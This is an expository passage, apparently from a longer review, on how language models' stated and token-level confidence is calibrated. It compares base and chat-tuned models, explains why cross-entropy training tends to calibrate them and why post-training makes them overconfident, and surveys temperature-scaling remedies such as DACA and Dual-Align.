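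Size also has little effect on another kind of calibration, for long passages of text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured how unpredictable text was to a model, comparing the model's own writing with human writing. The two should match, but base models' writing becomes more unpredictable as it gets longer. For stories and encyclopedia articles, the calibration error was roughly proportional to size raised to the power −0.05, so a tenfold increase in size lowered the error by only about 11%. For computer code, the power was about −0.3, and the same increase halved the error. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to mistakes that build up as a model continues from its own text. This doesn't happen on exams, where the answer is a single token.

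### When accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence

A model's calibration error can fall even if its confidence never changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the simplest case. If a model has the same confidence q in every answer and its accuracy a is lower than q, then

ECE = q − a

If a model gives every answer a confidence of .9, raising its accuracy from 50% to 85% reduces its ECE from .40 to .05, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

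Shen found something close to this in August 2026 in 11 small post-trained models, which had to state a percentage along with each answer. These are the results for the five Qwen2.5 models on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | .497 | .522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | .210 | .492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | .229 | .554 |
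| 7 billion | 87.9% | .043 | .579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | .023 | .655 |

The largest model's ECE is less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. The median stated confidence was between .80 and 1.00 for every model on both exams, so calibration improved because accuracy rose to match that confidence, not because larger models became more cautious. The AUROC improved much less than the ECE, from about chance to .655. On TruthfulQA, which is harder, the 14-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 78.5% and an ECE of .129, so its good result on ARC-Challenge depended partly on the easier questions.

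These are verbalised confidences, and base models' answer probabilities behave differently. If Gemma 3 4B had given every top answer a probability of .9, its all-option ECE would have been about .20, given its accuracy of 49.5%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured .062, so its average confidence must have been much lower than .9. Base models' confidence therefore largely follows their accuracy, and Shen's explanation can't account for all of their good calibration. It could still account for part of any improvement in calibration with size if small models are somewhat overconfident and large ones are equally confident but more accurate.

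This is also a reason to be cautious about larger models' good results in studies that use only stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, reports that calibration generally improved with scale, but it measures calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) used a measure based on ranking instead and found no systematic trend with size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral, but the smaller model had better ranking scores on MMLU and a medical exam.

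### Comparing models at equal accuracy

One remedy is to compare the models at the same accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did for three pairs of small and large models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They tested verbalised confidence, P(True) and agreement between repeated answers, but not answer probabilities.

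They controlled for accuracy in three ways: keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighting the more accurate model's answers to match the other model's accuracy, and having both models judge the same pool of answers. These controls changed which model was better calibrated in up to 53% of the comparisons between sizes, depending on the method and the measure. Of their five datasets, MMLU-Pro gave the most stable results. When they also counted comparisons between models with and without reasoning, the same model had the lower ECE before and after all three controls in half of the cases on MMLU-Pro, compared with about a quarter or fewer on the other datasets.

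But reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look bad. Suppose a large model gives all its answers a confidence of .9 and gets 90 of 100 right. To match a small model with 60% accuracy, the researcher counts each right answer as two-thirds of an answer and each wrong one as four. The 90 right answers now count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones as 40:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
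| Large model, unweighted | .9 | .9 | 0 |
| Large model, reweighted | .9 | .6 | .30 |
| Small model | .7 | .6 | .10 |

The small model seems better calibrated after the correction, even though the large model's confidence was exactly right. The large model's answers at .9 were correct 90% of the time, and the reweighting made it look overconfident. Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong can have a similar effect, because it removes the questions that only the better model got right. Yang and colleagues found that these two methods typically produced the most reversals. Having both models judge the same answers avoids the problem, but it measures how well they judge answers rather than their confidence while answering.

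The same difficulty affects a May 2026 test on MMLU-Pro by Hager, Zeng and Andrews, reported in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They took three post-trained models and kept only the science, health and engineering questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. Each model therefore had 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones, an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size, from 8 billion to 12 billion to 14 billion parameters. Hager and colleagues conclude that larger models may be worse calibrated on hard questions when accuracy is equal.

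The selection probably favoured the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. It raised Llama's accuracy by almost 18 points, from 36.6% on the full test, and lowered that of the largest model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by almost 14 points, from 68.0%. Removing many of an overconfident model's errors makes it look better calibrated, while removing many of a calibrated model's right answers makes it look overconfident. On the full test, the order was reversed, with Brier scores of .423 for Llama, .387 for Gemma 3 12B and .265 for Phi-4 when the researchers measured confidence after the answer.

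The test has other limits. The three models come from three companies, so they differ in much more than size. Hager and colleagues point out that the remaining questions are likely to be the very easy and the very hard ones. They also used probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right, instead of the models' answer probabilities. They trained the probes on questions so easy that the models got over 90% of them right, so the Brier scores partly reflect how well each probe worked on much harder questions.

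A reliability diagram separates calibration from accuracy more safely because it groups answers by confidence rather than by whether they were right. If a small and a large model are both right 80% of the time at a confidence of .8, they are equally well calibrated at that level, however many answers each has there. The AUROC is also useful because giving all the right answers one weight and all the wrong answers another doesn't change it, so a model can't raise its AUROC just by having a larger share of right answers.

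### Exams close to their maximum score

High accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if a model is overconfident in every bin, its top-answer ECE is at most 1 minus its accuracy. The limit is .40 at 60% accuracy and .05 at 95%. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit and found that, among overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond the limit's effect.

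High accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, but not how underconfident, and some accurate models are underconfident. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested two 70-billion-parameter models from Meta on multiple-choice questions about patients. Llama 3.1 was right 95.7% of the time and had an ECE of .123, while Llama 3.3 was right 95.0% of the time and had an ECE of .039. If ECE was calculated from the models' confidence in their top answers, overconfidence can account for at most .043 of Llama 3.1's ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The two models' ECEs also differ threefold, even though the models are the same size and almost equally accurate.

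Exam scores are reaching this range quickly. Hager and colleagues report that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. Base models still have more room to improve on MMLU, where the best of the six in the June 2026 study scored 81.4%. But developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so recent tests of those models mostly use post-trained versions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight other models to state their confidence in each MMLU-Pro answer as a percentage.

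Mistakes in the answer key distort measured calibration more as scores rise. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but 4% of the questions have the wrong option marked as correct, at random. A model that is really right 95% of the time, with a mean confidence of .95, would get a measured accuracy of about 91.3% and look 3.7 points overconfident. A model that is really right 60% of the time, with a mean confidence of .60, would look only 1.9 points overconfident, about half as much, because it has fewer right answers that could be marked wrong and sometimes picks the wrongly marked option by luck.

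The faulty key distorts measured calibration most at high confidence. Of the answers that the stronger model gives with a confidence of .99, the key would mark about 5% as wrong instead of 1%. To correct this, experts can recheck the key without seeing the models' answers. Rechecking only the questions on which a strong model was marked wrong would bias the result in its favour, because the experts would find the errors that had lowered its score and miss those that had raised it.

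## Why training on text can produce calibrated answers

Developers don't train base models to be calibrated. They train them to predict the next token, and calibration seems to come as a by-product. The likeliest explanation starts from the quantity that this training minimises, the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

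Training changes the model's weights to lower its average log loss over a huge amount of text. Researchers use the same measure to score exam answers.

### What overconfidence costs

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Suppose a model gives its top letter a probability of .7 on many exam questions and is right on 60% of them. Its expected loss per question is

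−(.6 ln .7 + .4 ln .3) = .696

If it gave those letters .6 instead, the expected loss would be

−(.6 ln .6 + .4 ln .4) = .673

The change reduces the loss by .023 per question. Lowering the probability further, to .5, would raise the loss again, to .693. The calculation treats the other three letters as a single outcome, but the reduction is the same when they are separate if they share the extra .1 in proportion to their existing probabilities.

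Correcting a calibration error reduces the loss, but the reduction shrinks much faster than the error. A model that gives a probability of .62 where .6 would be right can reduce its loss by only .0008, while correcting an error five times as large would reduce it by more than twenty times as much. Training on this loss should therefore remove large calibration errors, but it may leave small ones.

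### A low loss doesn't guarantee calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes base models' calibration to training that minimises cross-entropy, which brings their probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in the training data. If the data represent the task well, a model's confidence will match how often it is right.

A model that matched those frequencies perfectly would be calibrated. Real models fall well short of that, and a model can reach the lowest loss its design allows and still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that fits an S-shaped curve. In the paper's example, half the cases belong to class 0, with values of x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half belong to class 1, with values spread evenly from −1 to 3.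 Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the right probability for class 1 is .5. But the curve has to keep rising, and the lowest-loss curve gives class 1 a probability of about .79 at x = 0.9.

Anyone could improve this model without looking at x, by replacing every prediction of .79 with .5. Logistic regression can't make that correction because the result would no longer be an S-shaped curve, but a deep neural network is flexible enough to make it.

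### When no easy correction is left

Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based only on the model's own probability lowers its expected loss. One such correction is "whenever the model gives .7, change it to .6". This lowers the loss if answers at .7 are right 60% of the time, but if they are right 70% of the time, any change raises it. The condition, called local loss optimality, is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, because a model can be ignorant of many facts even when relabelling its probabilities wouldn't lower its loss.

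The argument that real training reaches this point is partly informal. A few extra layers in a network could carry out the correction, so developers would probably have lowered the loss already if it were that easy. The training algorithm may also find such simple changes by itself. Błasiok and colleagues prove this only for idealised training that minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity. After such training, a correction that adds at most one unit of complexity can't reduce the loss by more than the penalty for one unit.

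The condition concerns the loss on new data, so it also helps explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were overconfident. Those classifiers were trained on small datasets, where a lower loss on the training images didn't guarantee a lower loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models track the loss on text kept out of training and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care mainly about the error rate and often keep training after the loss starts to rise.

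Kalai and colleagues have a shorter argument with a weaker conclusion. They take all the texts whose probability under the model is above some threshold and multiply those probabilities by the same factor. If the model gives this group a total probability of .7 and the group makes up .6 of real text, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor is .7 − .6 = .1. Reducing the factor slightly would lower the loss, so the two totals must be equal when the loss is at a minimum. But this result applies to only one threshold, and errors within the group can cancel, so the model can still have a large ECE.

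*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) reports a search for easy corrections to the predictions of 45 base models. The researchers fitted a correction with two adjustable numbers to the probability of the most likely next token, using half of 96 recent web texts. They scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The largest reduction in loss was 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and for one model the correction made the loss slightly worse. More flexible corrections reduced the loss by at most about 0.34%.

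These reductions in loss are small, but even moderate miscalibration raises the loss only slightly. Pythia's 0.044% is about .001 per token, roughly the reduction from correcting an error of two percentage points in the exam example. This is consistent with the measured ECEs, which were between 0.4 and 1.6 points on next-token predictions for the Pythia and Qwen models. The test is good evidence that base models are close to calibrated on web text. It can't rule out that an untried correction would reduce the loss more, and it didn't include exams.

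### From single tokens to whole answers

The correction is simple when the answer is a single letter. To lower the top letter's probability from .7 to .6, the model has to lower that letter's odds from .7/.3 to .6/.4, which means subtracting .44 from its logit. The model has already computed the probabilities of all four letters by then, so it has all the information the correction requires.

The probabilities of longer answers are harder to correct. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". To lower the total probability of these answers from .7 to .6, it has to change the probabilities of the opening words, before it has named a city. It can do this only if it has some internal estimate of which answer is likely to follow each opening.

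Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theory to such answers in November 2025. Their argument has three steps with different degrees of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model is miscalibrated, some simple adjustment of its answer probabilities would lower its loss. | A full proof, for any way of grouping answers by meaning |
| Training has already made every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. | An assumption, backed by a proof of a similar but weaker result |
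| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. | A proof that such a model needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment, but no proof that training would find the circuit |

A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers, even if it can't identify the correct one. For example, a model that can't determine whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra can still predict that it would write "Sydney" 40% of the time.

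Multiple-choice exams are the easiest case because the answer is a single token. The model's distribution over answers is its next-token distribution, and there is no later text to predict. For exams, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, which assumes that training has already made the easy adjustments.

The argument also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the whole distribution would require adjustments that depend on every probability at once, and Nakkiran and colleagues think this family of adjustments is generally too large to learn. The problem is much smaller with four answer letters than with all possible answers to an open question, but the theory still gives less reason to expect calibration for the options the model ranks second, third and fourth.

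### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues used the theory to predict that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and that reinforcement learning or written reasoning before the answer can break this calibration. Earlier studies had reported versions of all three results, so their tests of these predictions were not entirely blind. Their main contribution was a single explanation for findings that had seemed unrelated.

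The researchers ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models). The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics questions, after writing out their reasoning. As before, a model's confidence in its most common answer was that answer's share of 50 samples.

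Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration was about as good with full sentences as with short answers, even though a sentence can word the same answer in many ways. This supports the idea that calibration depends on predicting the answer's meaning rather than its wording.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. This is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it, because the theory covers only models trained with cross-entropy. The most informative comparison involved three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs. Because the three models share an origin, the comparison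 suggests that the training objective caused the difference. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues no longer single out reinforcement learning, and instead attribute the miscalibration to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers to a question was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, the confidence is .60 even though the most common answer is nearly certain to be right. According to the theory, a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so it could not have learned during training to adjust its confidence. Post-trained models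 that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder mathematics set, and the theory doesn't predict the direction of either error.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to output, immediately after the question, the final answers that the original model would have given, then measured how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the model's actual one. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K, the models that could easily predict their own answers also had low calibration error. The check needs no answer key, so researchers could in principle use it to forecast calibration on unlabelled questions. But the evidence comes from one model family and one dataset. Most of the poorly predicted cases also involved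 written reasoning, so something else about reasoning could have caused both the poor predictions and the poor calibration.

### Exams are not ordinary text

Strictly, the theory applies only to text like the training data. Low loss on the training text as a whole doesn't guarantee calibration on exams, because errors on exams can cancel against errors elsewhere. Suppose the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time on exams and 71% of the time in other text. If exams supply one in eleven of those answers, the model is right 70% of the time overall and looks calibrated at that confidence level. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that no easy adjustment would lower the model's loss on any of the test sets taken separately.

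Training on text may calibrate a model on exams specifically, because a model that can recognise a certain kind of question can learn an adjustment for that kind alone. Exams are easy to recognise from their lettered options and the word "Answer:". But exam answers are probably a tiny part of the training text. If they were one token in a million, correcting the ten-point error in the example would lower the average loss by only about 0.00000002. A model seems unlikely to learn an adjustment for such a small reduction alone. Good calibration on exams more plausibly comes from habits the model learned on a much wider range of text, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these carry over to exams.

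Fine-tuning results suggest that calibration depends on the training data as well as the loss. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned base models on instructions and example replies with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and found that calibration on MMLU got worse. They attribute this to a shift in distribution, because the models were trained on one kind of text and then given another. A proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy encourages accurate probabilities only on the data used in training. The finding is consistent with the Mistral result, where fine-tuning with cross-entropy damaged calibration less than preference training did, but it means that cross-entropy alone doesn't fully explain calibration.

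Training text can also be wrong. If 70% of the pages that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, a model that predicts text perfectly will give the misconception a probability of .7. That probability matches the text, but an exam will mark the misconception as wrong. Kalai and colleagues list such errors among the causes of false statements by base models. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions are unlike typical training text.

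### Where model size could matter

The two main explanations differ on how model size should affect calibration. If calibration comes from matching the training data closely, larger models should be better calibrated, because they match it more closely. If it requires only that no easy adjustment would improve the model's fit, small models can be calibrated too. The good calibration of base models with a billion parameters or fewer favours the second explanation, at least for open questions. But that explanation doesn't explicitly account for size, so it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic's larger models were better calibrated on lettered exams in 2022.

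Size could still affect calibration indirectly by making adjustments easier to learn. In the experiment with the Qwen2.5 models, the only poorly predicted case without written reasoning was the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answering in full sentences, and it was also poorly calibrated there. A small model might have similar trouble recognising an exam and adjusting its letter probabilities accordingly. Nakkiran and colleagues ran this experiment only on GSM8K, so it is unclear whether the same effect explains the trend on exams.

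## Measuring models that have been trained to chat

Training a model to chat can greatly change its calibration. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the base model Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of .062 on MMLU. The chat version answered more questions correctly, but its ECE was .421. A good reliability diagram for a base model therefore doesn't show that a chatbot built from it is well calibrated.

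### The first before-and-after comparisons

The best-known example is the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published by OpenAI in March 2023, which contains two reliability diagrams for a subset of MMLU, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. Both plot the probabilities of all four options. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of .007. The post-trained model's ECE is .074, about ten times as high.

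Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in July 2022. Besides their base models, they tested one that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that human raters prefer. Its answer probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, and the researchers suspected that this kind of training concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. But a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on several exams.

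### What a temperature of 2.5 does

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Suppose a chat model gives B a probability of .97 and the other three options .01 each. At T = 2.5 the power is .4. Since .97 to the power .4 is .988 and .01 to the power .4 is .158, the new probability of B is

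.988 / (.988 + 3 × .158) = .675

or about .68. The other options rise to about .11 each. The new confidence is correct if answers like this one are right 68% of the time, which only questions with known answers can establish.

Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same. It can change the ranking of different questions by confidence, though usually only a little, so the AUROC can shift slightly. For example, suppose the top option has a probability of .60 in one question, where the other three share the rest equally, and .55 in another, where one other option has .45. At T = 2.5, the first confidence falls to .38 and the second only to .52, which reverses their order.

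### Separating the training from the chat template

Chat models differ from base models in both their weights and the chat template around the prompt. Earlier studies had changed both at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated them by testing each tuned model twice on MMLU, first with the base model's plain prompt and then with the template.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template | Error rate, tuned, template |
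|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .066 | .118 | .167 | .309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .057 | .080 | .109 | .207 |
| Qwen3 4B | .043 | .240 | .242 | .270 |
| Qwen3 30B | .040 | .113 | .137 | .168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .062 | .384 | .421 | .419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .103 | .223 | .245 | .255 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. The template's effect differed between families. It harmed calibration about as much as tuning did in the two Llama models, but made almost no difference in Qwen3 4B. The sample was small, so a change of a point or two in one model could be chance. The template prompt also had a slightly different opening instruction, which may account for part of its effect.

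The researchers describe these scores as covering all four options, but the figures for the tuned models don't fit that description. Averaged over four options, a wrong answer can add at most .5 to the Brier score and a right one at most .25. With Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58.1%, the score can't exceed

.419 × .5 + .581 × .25 = .355

If the scores cover only the top answer, a model that is certain of every answer has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, here .419. The paper reports very similar values, .416 and .421, so its table probably contains top-answer scores. If the base models' scores were calculated the same way, doubling them before comparing them with other studies' top-answer figures would be a mistake.

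On this reading, the last two columns show how close each model came to being completely certain. Both Gemma models were about as overconfident as their accuracy allowed, while the Llama models' ECE was only about half their error rate.

Tuning also worsened calibration when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence with P(True) instead of answer probabilities. The average ECE rose from .096 for the base models to .272 after tuning. Adding the template raised the average to .288 but lowered the ECE for three of the six models, so the template's effect is less consistent than that of tuning.

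In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Tuning significantly worsened the calibration of many of the uncertainty measures they computed from next-token probabilities. On 421 general-knowledge questions, the probability of the top option was well calibrated for most models but very badly calibrated for the tuned versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model. When the models answered the same questions without a list of options, however, tuning improved the calibration of some measures.

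### Nearly all the probability on one option

In February 2026, Müller and colleagues published a comparison of models from five providers on MMLU, GPQA, ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics set GSM8K. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question, a pattern the researchers call polarisation. Calibration error was much higher on GPQA and the mathematics questions than on MMLU.

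Polarisation is different from overconfidence. A polarised model can have a low ECE on an easy exam, where near-certainty is almost justified. A model whose confidence ranges from .4 to .9 but is always ten points too high is overconfident without being polarised.

Mistral's tuned models from 2024 and 2025 were the main exception in the tests by Müller and colleagues, and reasoning models varied by provider. But two older Mistral models with 7 billion parameters were among the worst in the tests by Moore and colleagues. Müller and colleagues could not determine why some models were exceptions, because developers don't publish enough about their training.

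They also argue that no temperature can repair a polarised model, because the differences between its logits have become so large that they are mostly noise. If answers given with confidences of .97 and .9999 are both right about 70% of the time, no single temperature can calibrate both. A temperature of 2.5 lowers .97 to .68 but .9999 only to .95, while a temperature of 5.3 lowers .9999 to .70 but .97 to .44. This is a problem only if the differences between near-certain answers are noise. Müller and colleagues didn't test temperature scaling, and other studies suggest that these differences often contain useful information.

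### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models in 2024, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompts each. They let each model write its reply, found the answer letter in it, and recorded the probability the model gave that letter. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and their accuracy had little relation to their calibration error (r = −.21).

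Greater capability did not reliably improve calibration in the models Plaut and colleagues tested. This is a safer conclusion than theirs, which is that calibration does not improve as models become more capable. With 14 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −.67 to +.36, so the result is compatible with a considerable benefit from capability. Several of the models also come from the same families, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

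The figures from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues help explain why. In all three families, the larger tuned model has the lower ECE, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. ECE as a share of the error rate hardly changes with size, going from 54% to 53% for Llama, from 89% to 82% for Qwen and from 101% to 96% for Gemma. This share varies much more between families, and such variation could easily obscure any effect of accuracy in a mixed group of 14 models.

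Ranking improved with accuracy (r = .83). Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, had an average AUROC of .52, barely better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of .86. But accuracy doesn't completely determine ranking. Four of the models had accuracies between 67% and 69%, and their AUROCs ranged from .60 for SOLAR 10.7B to .76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why the ranking can survive

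Suppose post-training only tripled a model's logits. On a four-option exam, if the base model gave the top option .80 on an easy question and .50 on a harder one, with the rest shared equally among the other options, the tuned model would give .998 and .90. If the base model was calibrated, the tuned model is about 20 points too confident on the easy question and 40 points too confident on the harder one. But it is still more confident on the easy question, and dividing its logits by three would restore the original probabilities exactly.

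Real post-training also changes which answers a model prefers, so it never distorts confidence as regularly as in this example. Still, the example shows how a model's confidences can be useful for ranking answers even when they are useless as probabilities. The ranking may depend on differences that a reliability diagram can't show, such as .999 versus .9999, because both confidences fall in the same bin.

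Plaut and colleagues used the ranking to decide when a model should abstain. They gave 1 point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and minus 1 or minus 2 for a wrong answer. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. Applying this threshold improved the scores substantially. However, the threshold does not represent the probability of a right answer, so setting it at .90 would not guarantee that at most one answer in ten is wrong.

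### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Part of the answer may lie in how rewards work. Suppose a model's best estimate is that B has a 70% chance of being right and the other options 10% each, and that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks letters in proportion to these chances, its expected reward is

.7 × .7 + 3 × (.1 × .1) = .52

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and answer B has a .70 chance of being correct. The model's expected reward is highest, at .70, if it always picks B. This reward encourages the model to put all its probability on B, whereas log loss would penalise it for doing so. The theory that explains base models' calibration therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

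Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities. With the standard form of the penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

old p(i) × exp(r(i)/β)

where r(i) is the expected reward for option i and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = .2, the probability of B in the example rises from .70 to .98. A stronger penalty preserves more of the original uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the reward depends only on whether the letter is right, whereas chat training mostly rewards whole replies that people like.

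Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two explanations involving those preferences. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score replies during training in place of human raters, often favour high-confidence replies whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which training for the preferred reply makes a model neglect alternatives that could also be right. The second explanation fits polarisation more directly, because a reward for sounding sure affects the wording of a reply, and it is less obvious why it should also raise the probability of a single letter.

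Reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause, because fine-tuning on example replies also harms calibration. The amount of harm can depend on the examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three public collections of instructions and replies. Its ECE on MMLU was .113 after training on Alpaca, .050 after Tulu 3 and .038 after OpenHermes. Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, had an ECE of about .34 or .35 with all three. Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. These studies support several causes, but none establishes how much each contributes in a commercial chatbot, whose training combines them all.

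### Fitting a temperature to known answers

The standard remedy is to choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. A temperature that suits one subject may not suit another, as Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, found with Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed the ECE separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaged the results:

| Source of the temperature | Average ECE |
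|---|---|
| No correction | .260 |
| Known answers from the other 56 subjects | .119 |
| Prediction from the subject's questions, without answers | .078 |
| Known answers from the same subject | .062 |

The last row is a best case, because the researchers used the test subject's own answers. Much of the remaining .062 may be due to chance. The average subject has about 250 questions, and if these are spread over six bins at confidences near .5, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about .06.

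The third row shows the paper's proposed method. A small network, trained on other subjects, takes the model's internal representation of each question as input and predicts a temperature. The average of these predictions becomes the temperature for the whole subject. The method worked better than fitting a temperature to fewer than 30 known answers, and a network trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. But on the more varied tasks of BIG-Bench, the method did only about as well as a temperature fitted to other tasks.

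Researchers who publish a calibration diagram for a chat model should therefore state whether they applied a temperature and which questions they used to fit it. A temperature fitted to the exam itself makes the model look better calibrated than it will on new subjects.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is well calibrated, researchers can use its probabilities instead of an answer key to calibrate the tuned model. A method called DACA gives both models the same unlabelled questions and finds the temperature at which the tuned model's probabilities best match the base model's. It uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer, and matching it can make the tuned model underconfident.

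Luo and colleagues wanted to use the other questions too. They measured the answer probabilities at each layer of both models. When the models agreed on the answer, these probabilities developed similarly across the layers, and only the final confidence was inflated. When they disagreed, their probabilities separated sharply at some middle layer. Their method, Dual-Align, matches the final probabilities, as DACA does, and also how evenly support for the chosen answer is distributed over the layers after the separation. The second comparison gets more weight on questions where the models separate more sharply. The result is still a single temperature, and the base model isn't needed once that temperature is known.

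These are the ECEs of three tuned models on MMLU:

| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The Gemma row is evidence that extreme confidence can be corrected. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 23.8% implies an accuracy of at most about 76%. At that accuracy, giving every answer the same confidence would produce a Brier score of at least .40, summed over the four options. The fitted temperature lowered Gemma's score from .481 to .359. A single temperature can't add information about individual questions, so the near-certain probabilities must already have contained that information.

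Dual-Align was less successful on other sizes of Qwen2.5. It lowered the ECE from 20.7% to 9.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and only from 11.3% to 9.2% for the 32-billion one. (The same comparison lists the uncorrected 14-billion model at 23.8%, which conflicts with the 16.7% above. The 23.8% matches Gemma's figure down to the decimals and is probably a copying error.) The method also requires access to the base model, so people outside the company can't use it when the developer keeps that model private. It can make the tuned model better calibrated than the base model only by luck, so it is a poor choice for exams on which nobody has checked the base model's calibration.

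### Label smoothing during training

Developers can also try to prevent the damage. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model's target is a probability of 1 for the next token in the example reply. Label smoothing lowers this target to, say, .9 and spreads the other .1 evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the model no longer gains by approaching complete certainty. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with and without it and measured their ECE on MMLU with five solved examples:

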